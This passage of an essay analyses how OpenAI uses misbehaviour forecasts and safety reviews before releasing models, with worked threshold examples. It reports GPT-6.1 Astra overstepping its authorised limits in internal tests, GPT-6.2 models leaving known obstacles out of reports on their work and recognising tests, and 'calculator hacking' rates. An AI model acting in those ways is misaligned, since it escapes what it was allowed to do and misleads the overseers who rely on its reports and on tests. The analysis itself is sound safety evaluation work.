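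OpenAI has since added more formal steps, including a set of alignment tests that Astra models must pass before employees can use them widely. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI also now writes *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A forecast could be evidence in a safety case, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

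A developer could use a numerical rule that allows for forecast errors. Suppose it will accept at most 100 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns, and its forecasts are usually within a factor of two. It could hold back any model with a forecast above 50. GPT-5.4, with a forecast of 36.5, would have passed, and its measured rate of 63.4 would have been within the limit.

The same rule would have failed for calculator hacking. With a limit of 20 cases per 100,000, the developer would hold back any model with a forecast above 10. GPT-5.4 would have passed with its forecast of 1.7, but its measured rate was 35.2, well over the limit. To guard against a 21× error like this one, the developer would have to hold back any model with a forecast above about 1, which would stop nearly every release. Until large errors become rarer, it makes sense to investigate when a forecast is high, and to take only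 limited reassurance from a low one.

OpenAI seems to use the forecasts in roughly this way. It says it bases decisions on test scores, controlled experiments, adversarial testing, and observations from training and internal use. Combining these is sensible because each method is imperfect. But without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether a forecast influenced a decision, and a company under pressure to release a model can describe almost any small number as low.

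### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI later cited Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

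OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its internal tests can prevent a release. In April 2025, it had released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. It isn't clear whether deployment simulation had any part in the Astra decision, or how often the model overstepped its limits.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

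GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, so there is no production traffic to show how it would have behaved with customers. If OpenAI made a forecast for it, the forecast might have been much too high, but it can't be checked against real deployment. Internal use could supply some evidence, though only about OpenAI's own staff and their kind of work.

Holding back models also biases the record of forecasts that developers can check. Suppose two models would each fail in 100 of every 100,000 turns, and the developer forecasts 50 failures for the first and 200 for the second, each wrong by a factor of two. If it releases only models with forecasts below 150, it will release the first and learn that its forecast was too low, but it won't learn that the second forecast was too high. The stricter the developer's limit, the larger the share of its published forecasts that will prove too optimistic, even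 if the forecasting method has no such bias.
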